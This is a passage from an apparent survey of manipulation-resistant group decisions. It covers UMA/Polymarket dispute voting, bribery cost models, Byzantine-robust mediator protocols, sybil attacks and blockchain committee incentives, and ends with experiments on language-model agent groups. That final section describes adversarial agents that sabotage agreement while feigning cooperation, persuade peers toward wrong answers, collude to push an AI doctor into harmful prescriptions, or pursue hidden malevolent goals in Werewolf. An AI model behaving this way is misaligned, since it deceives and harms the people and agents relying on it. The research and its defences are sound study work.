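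UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month. These are UMA's own figures and compare only short periods. The list of approved proposers might have stopped a premature "yes" in the Ukraine market, but it doesn't restrain a large token holder once a question reaches a vote.

Token holders were still deciding disputes in the autumn of 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Polymarket is now testing a new version that can take answers from UMA, its rival Chainlink, or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for using it in new markets. UMA has built a contract to connect to this version, and OpenZeppelin, a security company, has reviewed the contract. UMA may therefore keep its role, though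 the new version will make it easier for Polymarket to use another source.

### Voters who bet on their own rulings

Better evidence of conflicting interests comes from a Wall Street Journal analysis from spring 2026, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. The Journal compared a year of betting and voting records and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result, and no rule stopped such voters from voting. The true number of these disputes may be higher, because most voters are anonymous and can bet through other accounts.

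One of them, who uses the name Scout, admitted he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. He sat on a committee that votes on behalf of other token holders and had accounted for 8% of recent votes. The committee's organisers dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. He thinks voters without bets spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while bettors have a reason to investigate.

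Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. The Journal's figures do not contradict this, because a voter with a stake in the outcome may vote the same way it would have without one, or may not change the result. In a disputed bet on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, 87% of the tokens supported the ruling. Removing the votes of Scout's entire committee would still have left a large majority, unless many others had voted as they expected the committee to vote. That possibility is hard to rule out because some traders treat the committee as a guide to the final result, the penalty gives voters a reason to follow it, and the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

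Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, provide an indirect check by asking language models to settle 259 disputes with only the information available before each UMA ruling. The best model agreed with UMA in 232 of them. Most rulings therefore look reasonable on the public evidence, although UMA's voters and the model could share a mistake. The other 27 may reflect corruption, but they may equally reflect model errors or badly worded questions. In one market with over $200 million in trading, the dispute was over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy's jacket and trousers counted as a suit.

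### The price of a corrupted outcome

Let V be the amount an attacker gains from a false result and C the amount it expects to spend, including any losses on its tokens. The attack is unprofitable if

V < C

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes UMA as designed to meet this condition, because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than an attacker could win. As a rough estimate based on the Ukraine case, 65% of 20 million votes at about $1.50 a token would cost around $20 million, and more if the purchases raised the price. That exceeds the $7 million traded in the minerals market but is far below the $200 million traded in the suit market. V is smaller than the trading volume in either market, because volume counts the same money repeatedly.

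But C is also smaller than the purchase price, because the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards. If the tokens lose a tenth of their value, an attacker who bought $20 million of them loses $2 million. *SoK* warns that a successful attack may lower the token price and make the next attack cheaper. Lambur's argument that voters protect the value of their tokens applies mainly to large holders with small bets. A voter with $1,000 in tokens and $5,000 at stake in a market would profit from a false ruling even if the tokens became worthless.

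A briber using Miller's scheme does not have to buy tokens. Let q be the probability that the falsehood wins and K the total it must pay if the truth wins. The attack is profitable on average if

q × V > (1 − q) × K

With 101 voters, K is at most 550. If the briber is 90% sure of success, a gain of more than 61 is enough.

### Deposits and appeals

A system can increase K by requiring deposits from voters and confiscating those of the minority. If each deposit is 100, the briber has to offer 111 to cover the lost reward and deposit plus a bonus of 1. K rises to 5,550, and an attack with a 90% chance of success needs a gain of more than 617. The attack is still free if success is certain. In a version that Buterin attributes to Paul Sztorc, minority voters lose more when the vote is closer, up to the full deposit at an even split.

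Deposits also punish honest mistakes. In the five-agent baseline, an honest voter is in the minority 25% of the time. With a reward of 10, honest voters lose money on average if the deposit is above about 29, so larger deposits are practical only for questions with clear answers. If an attack succeeds, the system takes the deposits of the voters who told the truth. Buterin (2015) observes in a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, that an attack on many such systems costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed.

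Appeals let a later group correct the result and decide who deserved the rewards. In the version Buterin considers, each round of voting determines the payments for the round before, so an attacker has to corrupt all later rounds too. But if the attacker credibly promises to bribe voters in some future round whoever wins, voters in earlier rounds will expect the false answer to win and vote for it. Corrupting thousands of rounds may then cost little more than corrupting one. Buterin also calculates that endless appeals raise the necessary bribe only to roughly the reward divided by the interest rate, because people value later payments less. With a reward of 10 and interest of 1% per round, the bribe would be 1,000, and a deposit of about that size would give the same protection more simply.

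Appeals also take time, during which bettors cannot collect their winnings. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA. This is quicker, but it gives one company the final decision.

### Ballots that voters cannot prove

A voter that cannot prove how it voted can take a bribe and still vote honestly. UMA's voters hide their votes at first but later reveal them, so a briber can wait for the reveal to check how they voted.

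Under a secret ballot, a briber can still promise an agent money if the group chooses Accept, which is like giving the agent a bet on that outcome. In the baseline group of 101, secrecy raises the price of one agent's vote from 0.000005 to 0.4. Secret ballots therefore offer the most protection in large groups, where votes are otherwise cheapest.

Secret ballots are difficult to combine with rewards for agreeing with the majority, because a voter can prove to a briber which side it took by showing whether it received the reward. To keep ballots secret, the system has to give up individual rewards and penalties, which give voters much of their reason to study the question. Secrecy would also have prevented the Journal from discovering how often voters had bets on their own rulings.

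### Excluding interested voters

UMA could bar people from voting on questions they have bet on. Because accounts are anonymous, the rule would mostly catch those who don't try to hide. It would also exclude some harmless voters, since an agent whose bet is below 0.4 in the baseline still follows its signal. Scout's claim that bettors do better research may be true, but the benefit is doubtful once they have bet, because they then want their side to win whatever else they find. Polymarket could instead limit the size of bets, which would reduce V for everyone but also reduce trading.

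None of these measures protects the evidence or the wording of the question. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that somebody had edited a map of the war in Ukraine to show a false Russian advance just as a Polymarket bet that relied on the map was settled. The advance later disappeared from the map. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, two bettors are suing Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. They say that it did, and that Polymarket afterwards changed the question to require public confirmation by that date. The court has not ruled on their claims. If they are right, UMA's voters could have applied the rules in front of them honestly and still given the wrong answer.

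## Protocols that tolerate agents with unknown goals

A group rarely knows which of its members has taken a bribe or placed a bet, so it can easily be wrong about what a member wants. Nash equilibrium guarantees that no agent gains by deviating if the assumed utility functions are correct, but it doesn't limit the harm to the others if an agent deviates anyway.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the problem with a bargaining game. If all the agents stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No agent gains by leaving, alone or with others, so staying is stable against coalitions of every size. But if even one agent leaves, the payoff for everyone who stays drops from 2 to 0.

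Suppose 100 agents are bargaining and one of them actually values leaving at 3, perhaps because a competitor is paying it to leave. It leaves, and the other 99 lose everything. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of having such a motive, all 100 stay only 37% of the time.

Halpern lists several reasons why agents behave unexpectedly, including faulty computers and a poor understanding of the game. Often, though, the analyst has assumed the wrong utilities. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, users got no files in return for sharing and took on some legal risk. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, as the standard assumptions predict, but the most active 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that these users may have enjoyed providing music to everyone else.

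### Resilience and immunity

A strategy profile is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents gains by deviating, and t-immune if no deviation by up to t agents makes the others worse off. A profile with both properties is (k,t)-robust. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, and a profile that is k-resilient for every k is a strong equilibrium. In the bargaining game, everyone staying is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune.

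Informative voting in the five-agent baseline is also not 1-immune, because one agent that votes against its signal makes the group less accurate. This holds even though no coalition of honest agents gains by deviating from it.

A profile can also be immune but useless. If all five agents always vote Accept, two deviators can't change the result, so the profile is 2-resilient and 2-immune, but the group ignores all its evidence.

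Exact immunity is hard to achieve in voting, because any vote that is sometimes pivotal can do some harm. Approximate immunity is more realistic in large groups where one vote is rarely pivotal. However, many games have no robust equilibrium. Halpern notes that robust equilibria are easier to find if the agents can use a mediator.

### What a mediator does

As in Gerardi and Yariv's proof, a mediator collects private reports from the agents and tells each of them what to do. Halpern's example is Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing. A group of soldiers, including a general, must attack or retreat. Some of them, possibly even the general, are traitors, or Byzantine agents, who may behave in any way. All the loyal soldiers must reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, it must be the one the general prefers. This is trivial with a mediator, because the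 general tells the mediator, who tells everyone else.

Without a mediator, a general and two soldiers cannot cope with one traitor among them. Suppose one soldier hears "attack" from the general, but the other soldier claims the general said "retreat". Either the general or the other soldier could be lying, and the first soldier cannot tell which.

Four soldiers can solve the problem when one of them is a traitor. The general sends an order to the other three, who tell each other what they heard. Each then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If the general is loyal, each loyal soldier has at least two correct versions. If the general is the traitor, the other three pass on their orders truthfully, so they all see the same three versions and make the same decision. A group of any size can solve the problem only if less than a third of its members are traitors.

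A mediator can't check whether the reports it receives are true, so a false report can do as much harm as one in a straw poll. A protocol that replaces the mediator produces the same results the mediator would have, including its mistakes.

### Replacing the mediator with talk

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out how large a group must be to replace a mediator with discussion. They allow for k self-interested agents and t possibly malicious agents, whom they prefer to think of as rational agents with utilities nobody else knows.

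A group of n agents can reproduce any (k,t)-robust equilibrium of the game with a mediator by talking to each other, provided n is greater than 3k + 3t. Here k is the maximum number of self-interested deviators and t the maximum number of arbitrary ones, so with one of each, the group needs at least seven agents to meet this condition. The agents don't need to know each other's utilities, and the discussion ends within a fixed number of rounds.

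The protocols come from secure multiparty computation, in which agents calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing them. Secrecy matters because an agent that could read the others' reports before sending its own would know when a lie would change the decision.

Secret sharing, a common building block, shows why seven agents are enough and six are not. An agent picks a random quadratic curve whose height at zero is its secret input, then gives each of the seven agents the curve's height at a different point. Two deviators comparing their points learn nothing about the input, because for every possible input, some quadratic with that height at zero passes through both points.

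To recover the input, the agents reveal all seven points. The two deviators may lie, but the true curve still passes through at least five points. Two different quadratics meet at most twice, so a false curve can pass through at most four points, the two false ones and two true ones. With six agents, the true curve might pass through only four points, as a false curve could, and the agents couldn't tell which was right. For k + t deviators, the same argument requires n > 3(k + t). The full protocols need further steps to deal with an agent that hands out inconsistent points when it first shares its input.

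### Punishments, broadcast and cryptography

Smaller groups can tolerate agents with unknown goals if they have additional tools. In the table, "approximate" means an agent may still gain a little by deviating, but the agents can make this gain as small as they like.

| What the agents have | n must exceed | Agents needed if k = 1 and t = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | 3k + 3t | 7 | Exact |
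| A punishment and known utilities | 2k + 3t | 6 | Exact |
| Broadcast | 2k + 2t | 5 | Approximate |
| Cryptography | k + 3t | 5 | Approximate |
| Cryptography and a registry of public keys | k + t | 3 | Approximate |

A punishment here is a strategy that makes every agent worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t agents refuse to take part. The threat deters self-interested agents, so each adds only two to the required number of agents instead of three. An agent with unknown goals still adds three, because the punishment might not deter it.

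In a vote between two options, the group has no such punishment if one agent is opposed to the others, because anything that makes the honest agents worse off makes the opposed agent better off. The group would need a third outcome that everyone dislikes, such as failing to decide.

With broadcast, everyone receives the same message and knows that the others have received it too, so an agent cannot say "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. With cryptography and a registry of public keys, agents can sign their messages. A soldier can then prove what the general told it by showing the signed order, which settles the dispute that three soldiers could not resolve. This works only if no agent has enough computing power to forge a signature.

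Abraham and colleagues prove that the bounds are tight. For any smaller group, there is at least one mediated equilibrium it cannot reach, although it may still reach others. They also show that some games among three self-interested agents have no solution with a fixed limit on the number of rounds, even with a punishment, because the threat stops deterring the agents at some point before the end. An earlier published protocol had such a limit, so it could not work in general.

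The practical value of these results depends on what the agents will trust. Three companies could hire an auditor as their mediator. Abraham and colleagues argue that groups on the internet form and change too quickly to do this, but they acknowledge that their protocols only move the trust elsewhere. The agents must trust private channels and, in the smallest groups, whoever runs the registry.

### Late messages

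All these group sizes are for networks where messages arrive on time. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) considers networks where every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time. The protocol then needs n > 4k + 4t, which means at least nine agents for one deviator of each kind.

The group needs the two extra agents to recover the secret from points on the curves. If two of nine agents are silent, the others can't wait for them, because the silent agents may be deviators that will never reply. But the silent agents may also be honest and have slow connections, in which case both deviators are among the seven that did reply. The group must therefore recover the secret from seven points, two of which may be false, as in the earlier case with seven agents.

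*Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that this bound is tight too. If the agents accept a small probability of error, seven agents are enough again. With a punishment and known utilities, eight are enough for an exact result. The punishment works here only if an agent can leave instructions, like a will, that take effect if the discussion never ends. These instructions let an agent that waits forever for a message still punish whoever withheld it.

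### Knowing what the adversary wants

These protocols need large groups because they assume nothing about the goals of t agents. Designers who know the adversary's goal can build a protocol around it. Groce and co-authors (2012) did this for consensus among honest agents when a rational adversary controls some of the other agents. According to *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (Clementi, Gualà and colleagues, 2018), the 2012 protocol reaches consensus, but it assumes that no agent crashes and does not guarantee each agent's choice a fair chance of winning.

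A common assumption about agents' goals is "solution preference". *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (Afek, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) defines this to mean that an agent never prefers a failed protocol to one that produces a legal result. A legal result can be incorrect. For example, if a group has to agree on the output of a calculation, any output that all the agents accept is legal, and an agent may lie to get the output it prefers.

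Solution preference lets honest agents deter cheating by threatening to abort the protocol if they detect it. Suppose a group tosses a shared coin and one agent wants heads. If it cheats, it gets heads unless the others notice, in which case the protocol fails. If the agent considers failure as bad as tails, it cheats whenever the risk of detection is below 50%. If it considers failure worse than tails by the same amount that tails is worse than heads, it cheats only when the risk is below 25%.

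Clementi and colleagues use this threat in a protocol for fair consensus. Each agent supports one option, and an option's chance of winning must equal its share of support, as if the group had drawn one ballot at random. The protocol has four main steps:

1. Each agent picks some random numbers and recipients for them, and shares this plan with any agents that ask.
2. The agents send the numbers. Each adds up the numbers it receives, and the remainder after division by a large fixed number is its score.
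3. The agents pass on the lowest score they have seen, along with the list of numbers behind it. The option of the agent with the lowest score wins.
4. The agents compare the winner's list with the plans from the first step, and the protocol fails if they don't match.

An agent can't choose its own score, because the score depends on numbers from other agents. If it invents or hides some of those numbers, the plans are likely to expose it. Clementi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, coalitions can't profit from cheating if their size grows more slowly than n/log n.

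An agent that wants the protocol to fail only has to send someone an altered copy of the winning list, because the protocol fails if two agents hold different versions. The threat to abort deters an agent that wants its own option to win, but it gives a saboteur what it wants. The group is then like Halpern's bargainers, whose strategy profile is stable against self-interested agents but does not protect them from one that prefers to leave the table. The assumption of solution preference rules out saboteurs, and Afek and colleagues say that agents without it "would simply be Byzantine faults".

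Accidental failures also cause difficulties, because a self-interested agent can pretend to have crashed. Clementi and colleagues cite a proof by Halpern and Vilaça that no protocol for fair consensus is a Nash equilibrium if an adversary can choose both the starting preferences and the pattern of crashes. But an equilibrium exists under reasonable conditions if crashes occur at random.

### Posing as several agents

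The bounds on k and t are numbers of participants, but on a network one agent may be able to pose as several. Suppose a partisan for Accept joins four honest agents with baseline signals and uses three identities. It casts three of the seven votes, so Accept needs only one more vote to win. Group accuracy falls to 0.616, compared with 0.784 if the partisan has a single vote.

Honest agents can detect extra identities if they know how many participants there should be. Afek and colleagues examine how precisely agents need to know this number. Suppose a fair lottery chooses the leader, and the true number of agents is equally likely to be 10 or 11. If an agent adds one false identity, it doubles its number of tickets when there are really 10 agents, but when there are 11, the others count 12, more than the maximum, and abort. Its chance of becoming leader is 9.1% if it cheats and 9.5% if it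 doesn't. If the true number were equally likely to be 10, 11 or 12, the false identity would go unnoticed more often, and cheating would raise the agent's chance from 9.1% to 11.6%. This matches their general result that, when all sizes in a range are equally likely, leader election has an equilibrium only if the largest possible size exceeds the smallest by at most one.

Other tasks tolerate more uncertainty about the number of agents. Suppose the agents must calculate something from all their private inputs, such as whether the sum is odd or even, and nobody can predict the result without every input. Afek and colleagues show that such tasks have an equilibrium if the largest possible number of agents is less than twice the smallest, for example between 10 and 19. If the agents know no upper limit, no protocol is an equilibrium for every task of this kind.

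*Cheating by Duplication* (Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy, 2017), an earlier version of this work, explains the reason. A cheater that imitates a large part of the network collects messages that the real agents would otherwise have exchanged among themselves. It can then work out the result before they can and, if it doesn't like the result, change the messages it has yet to send. If the size of the network has no limit, the cheater can always imitate a part large enough to learn the result first.

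A group can base voting power on something hard to duplicate instead of counting identities. UMA counts tokens, so splitting them among several accounts brings no extra votes. Proof-of-stake blockchains tie influence to the tokens that participants put at risk. These rules stop participants from gaining influence by opening more accounts, but they do not ensure that participants do their work.

### A committee that has to check proposals

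Many of these blockchains use committees to approve blocks, the batches of transactions added to the ledger. *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) models such a committee as a game. In each round one member proposes a block, and the others decide whether to check it and whether to vote for it. If it gets enough votes, the committee accepts it and stops. Otherwise the next member makes a proposal.

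Of the n members, f are Byzantine. They propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid blocks. The rest are self-interested, and four amounts determine their payoffs:

- Checking a block costs a member C.
- Voting costs c.
- If the committee accepts a block, each member that voted for it receives a reward R.
- If the committee accepts an invalid block, every self-interested member loses κ, because the blockchain's reputation suffers.

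The model assumes κ > R > C > c. Members can see each other's votes but not whether anyone has checked. For example, a committee might have ten members, two of them Byzantine, and require six votes for acceptance, with C = 2, c = 1, R = 10 and κ = 40.

If all eight self-interested members check every block and vote only for valid ones, the committee works well. An invalid block gets two votes and a valid one gets eight. But this is not an equilibrium, because a member that skips the check and votes anyway saves 2 and raises an invalid block's total only to three, which doesn't change the result. *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, a later working paper by Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, proves that having every self-interested member check is not an equilibrium whenever the required number of votes exceeds the largest possible number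 of Byzantine members by more than one.

### Three equilibria in one committee

If every member skips the check, the committee accepts every block, and no single member can stop an invalid one. When a block is invalid, a member that votes without checking gets 10 − 1 − 40 = −31, while a member that checks and refuses to vote gets −2 − 40 = −42. When a block is valid, a member gets 9 without checking and 7 with checking. Voting without checking is better in both cases. The working paper shows that this equilibrium exists if C is at most κ/(n − 1), which is 4.4 here. Invalid blocks can therefore pass even if the Byzantine members are far too few to approve them alone.

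In another equilibrium, no self-interested member votes. One extra vote can't get a valid block accepted, so casting it would waste the voting cost of 1. The committee therefore accepts no blocks, valid or invalid. Refunding the cost of voting would remove the reason to abstain. Refunding the cost of checking wouldn't work, because the committee can't see who has checked.

There is also a good equilibrium, in which exactly ν − f − 1 members vote blindly and the others check the block first, where ν is the number of votes needed. In the example, three members vote blindly. If these are members 8, 9 and 10, an invalid block gets at most two Byzantine votes and three blind ones. This is one vote short, so a blind vote by any of the other members could be decisive.

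For a member that is supposed to check, the first proposer has a 2/9 chance of being Byzantine. If it is, the other Byzantine member has a 5/8 chance of being among the first seven. Voting without checking would therefore let an invalid block through about 14% of the time. The expected loss of about 5.6 exceeds the checking cost of 2, so the member checks.

| Behaviour of self-interested members | Valid blocks | Invalid blocks | Average payoff |
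|---|---|---|---|
| None vote | Rejected | Rejected | 0 |
| All vote without checking | Accepted | Accepted | 0.1 |
| First seven members check, last three vote blindly | Accepted | Rejected | 6.6 if they check, 8.8 if they don't |

All the self-interested members prefer the last equilibrium, but they have to agree on who checks, and those who check earn less. The working paper proposes having the protocol assign the roles by telling only members below a certain position to check. Each member then does best by following the instruction if it expects the others to do so. The equilibrium also requires κ to be large enough to make checking worthwhile and R large enough to cover the costs.

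### High and low quorums

The number of votes required affects what the Byzantine members can do and whether the others have a reason to check. With ten members, two of them Byzantine, the possibilities are as follows.

| Votes needed | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The Byzantine members can approve invalid blocks alone |
| 3 | Checking by every self-interested member can be an equilibrium |
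| 4 to 7 | Some members must vote blindly to give the others a reason to check |
| 8 | A valid block needs the vote of every self-interested member |
| 9 or 10 | The Byzantine members can block every valid block by not voting |

As an alternative to assigning roles, Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues suggest setting the quorum one above the largest possible number of Byzantine members. Here the quorum would be three, and an invalid block already has two votes, so any blind vote gets it accepted. The bad equilibria remain, however, because one member still can't change the result if the others all vote blindly or all abstain.

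The rule also works less well if the committee usually has fewer Byzantine members than the maximum. In the example, checking has a cost of 2 and accepting an invalid block causes a loss of 40, so a member checks only if a blind vote would let an invalid block through at least 5% of the time. Suppose that nine committees in ten have only one Byzantine member. If everyone else checks, a blind vote then lets an invalid block through only about 2% of the time, so the member skips the check. Planning for a second adversary that is rarely present thus removes the incentive to check.

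Both good arrangements leave an invalid block one vote short of approval, because members check only if their own votes might be decisive. A third Byzantine member could supply the missing vote. The three Byzantine members could then approve an invalid block alone if the quorum is three, or with the three blind votes if it is six. A wider margin would make the committee safer if members always checked, but it would also give each member less reason to check.

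### Fines and outside bets

Fines give members a reason to check whether a block is valid even when their vote would not decide the outcome. In *Committee-Based Blockchains as Games between Opportunistic Players and Adversaries*, the journal version of the working paper, Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2024) add "slashing", which takes part of the deposit of anyone who voted for an invalid block that the committee accepted. They find that free-riding still leads to invalid blocks if slashing is limited, and they propose a modified protocol that produces only valid blocks in equilibrium.

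In the ten-member example, a fine must exceed 18 to make checking worthwhile for a member when all the others vote blindly. A member that checks pays 2 and, in the 2/9 of cases where the block is invalid, gives up a net reward of 9. But even a large fine doesn't make it an equilibrium for everyone to check under a quorum of six. If the others all check, the committee rejects every invalid block, so a member that votes blindly is never fined.

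The model also assumes that every self-interested member loses when the committee accepts an invalid block. *CoBRA* (2025), a paper on securing proof-of-stake blockchains, warns that outside financial markets may give members a reason to undermine the system. For example, a member might have bet that the blockchain's currency will fall, and win 60 if the committee accepts an invalid block. After losing 40 as a committee member, it still gains 20. Its payoffs within the committee are the same as the other members', but it will vote like a Byzantine member, and in the example its vote is enough to get an invalid block accepted.

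## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The protocols above protect a group only if its honest members follow them exactly. Language models that communicate in ordinary sentences may not, and they can fail to agree even when they all have the same goal. Researchers have studied such groups by giving one or more members a different goal, a fixed script or wrong answers to repeat.

### Stalemates over a number

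In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round, the agents propose numbers, give reasons, read each other's proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. The agents don't prefer any particular number.

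Without an adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs with 4, 8 or 16 honest agents ended in valid agreement. This should be easy, since the agents would agree in the second round if they all announced their starting numbers and then adopted the lowest. The rate was 15.8% for the small model Qwen3-8B and 67.4% for the larger Qwen3-14B. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

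Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of adversaries. They instructed the adversaries to stop the honest agents from agreeing while appearing cooperative, and counted a timeout as a win for the adversaries. Agreement collapsed with even one adversary. Almost all the failures were stalemates, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. With only 25 runs per setting, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement extends up to 13% even if every run times out.

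The stopping rule explains only part of this. If adversaries never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so when there are three or four adversaries. But with one adversary, six honest votes are enough, the same as with none. A lone adversary must therefore have caused the stalemates through its proposals and arguments, or through the honest agents' reaction to them. The lowest-number rule would still have brought the honest agents to a single number, though possibly the adversary's.

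The wording of the task may also have contributed. One line in the instructions to honest agents required all agents to propose the same number, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for an adversary that did not intend to agree.

Warning agents about adversaries also reduced agreement, even when no adversary was present. Qwen3-14B groups reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when their instructions described everyone as honest, but in 59.1% when the instructions warned that adversaries might exist. Groups given the warning took twice as long to agree. If Berdoz and colleagues divided their 600 runs evenly, the difference of 16 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points. The experiment had no version whose instructions left out both the warning and the assurance that everyone was honest, so the assurance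 may account for part of the difference.

### Honest agents after a betrayal

In the number game, players who trust a deviator lose only time. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a game in which misplaced trust can also lower a player's payoff. Four players each choose to hunt stag or hare. A player that hunts hare always gets 3. A player that hunts stag gets 10 if all four do so, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each player broadcasts one word.

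The main experiment put Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 in one group and ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition. The adversary followed a script that always announced "stag" but then hunted hare, every time in one condition and half the time in another. When it hunts hare, it ruins the result for everyone who still cooperates, like the agent that leaves Halpern's bargaining table. It also gives up its own chance at the payoff of 10, so a player that cared only about these payoffs would have no reason to copy it while the others cooperated.

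The first three columns of results come from El Mir and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two follow from the payoffs.

| Adversary | Rounds in which all hunt stag | Honest choices of stag | Average honest payoff | If honest agents always hunted stag | If they always hunted hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% ± 13 | 89% ± 8 | 8.0 ± 1.4 | 10 | 3 |
| Hunts hare half the time | 12% ± 7 | 61% ± 8 | 2.4 ± 0.7 | 5 | 3 |
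| Always hunts hare | 0% | 50% ± 4 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

The 0% in the last row is unavoidable, because one hare hunter is enough to prevent a joint stag hunt. Stag is worth choosing only if the chance that all three others will choose it is above 30%, but many honest agents kept choosing it after the adversary had broken its word once. Their rate of choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second and was still 38% in the fifth, so their average payoff was half of what they would have received by choosing hare.

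Against the adversary that defected half the time, the honest agents would have averaged 5 if they had all kept hunting stag. But some stopped hunting stag while others continued, so they averaged less than half that. The adversary averaged slightly more than they did, 2.6, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

Models reacted differently. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 32 games in which they were honest players, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. For two other models, the reaction varied with group size. GPT-4o switched for good in all 27 of its games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17 of 17 games in groups of four and 8 of 14 in groups of six. These results, from the same paper, cast doubt on El Mir and colleagues' treatment of models that switch and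 models that rarely do as two stable types.

Suspicion reduced cooperation as much here as in the number game. El Mir and colleagues ran games without an adversary in which each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. All four players hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they were told about this limit, and in every round when they weren't. The second version also didn't tell them how many players there were. That may have helped, because in games where players could see every message, cooperation rose from 70% to 100% when the number was left out. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference comes from knowing about the hidden messages.

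### Persuasive deviators

A deviator in a debate can change other agents' votes as well as cast its own. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one adversary in debates between language models and had it argue confidently and coherently for wrong answers. This lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the instructions.

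The jury model shows why larger groups may not be safer. Suppose that honest agents are right 70% of the time and that the adversary persuades some of the agents that are right to switch. If it persuades more than two in seven of them, honest agents' accuracy drops below 50%, and adding agents eventually makes the group worse. If each of them has an independent one-in-three chance of being persuaded, a group of five is right 26% of the time and a group of 101 only 22%. If the adversary cast one hostile vote but persuaded no one, the larger group would almost never be wrong.

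Kraidia and colleagues also found that two common ways of improving answers could make the adversary more convincing. Generating several arguments and keeping the best made flawed arguments seem more credible, and so did looking up supporting documents, even when the documents were of poor quality.

An agent can have this kind of influence without a hostile goal or deception. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates between GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast about photographs of plants. Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times to explain a changed verdict. Grok was among the least accurate of the three, but it swayed the others by being confident and revising its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases.

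The risk is similar when one model combines the work of others. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a mixture of agents, in which several models write answers and later models merge them. According to Berdoz and colleagues, the study found that one deceptive agent could cancel the whole benefit of using several models. A model that merges answers may weight them unequally, so one misleading answer can count for more than one vote.

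In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested an extreme case in which several assistants colluded to persuade an AI doctor to make harmful prescriptions. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on 50 clinical questions. The assistants had to convince only the doctor, which made the final decision, and their false agreement looked like independent confirmation.

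A verifier that checked each decision against clinical guidelines restored accuracy to 100%. If the system answered all 50 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy starts at 93%. The verifier worked because it used evidence that the assistants could not change. It offers less protection when the guidelines are out of date or don't cover the case, and the group has to trust the verifier as it would a mediator.

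### Changed objectives in Werewolf

Changing the conditions under which an agent wins is closer to giving it a different utility function than instructing it to mislead is, because the agent has to work out for itself how to behave. Researchers have changed the winning conditions in the game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the rest try to identify them and vote them out.

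*Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* describes games in which some players received benevolent, individualistic or malevolent objectives that could conflict with their team's. These players often achieved their new objectives, and the effects were larger when their role gave them more power. They adapted their arguments and votes to the new objective and remained coherent. *Even More Deception* (2026) similarly divides goals into helping, neutral and hindering, and defines each by what counts as winning. Its games have eight players and run on Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-5 mini.

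The results suggest that language models can pursue a goal that differs from their team's without detailed instructions. They are weaker evidence about ordinary committees, because Werewolf players expect some of the others to lie and because success at a private objective doesn't measure how much the team lost. A malevolent player may also succeed easily, since making a team lose can take less skill than making it win.

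### Defences and their measured effects

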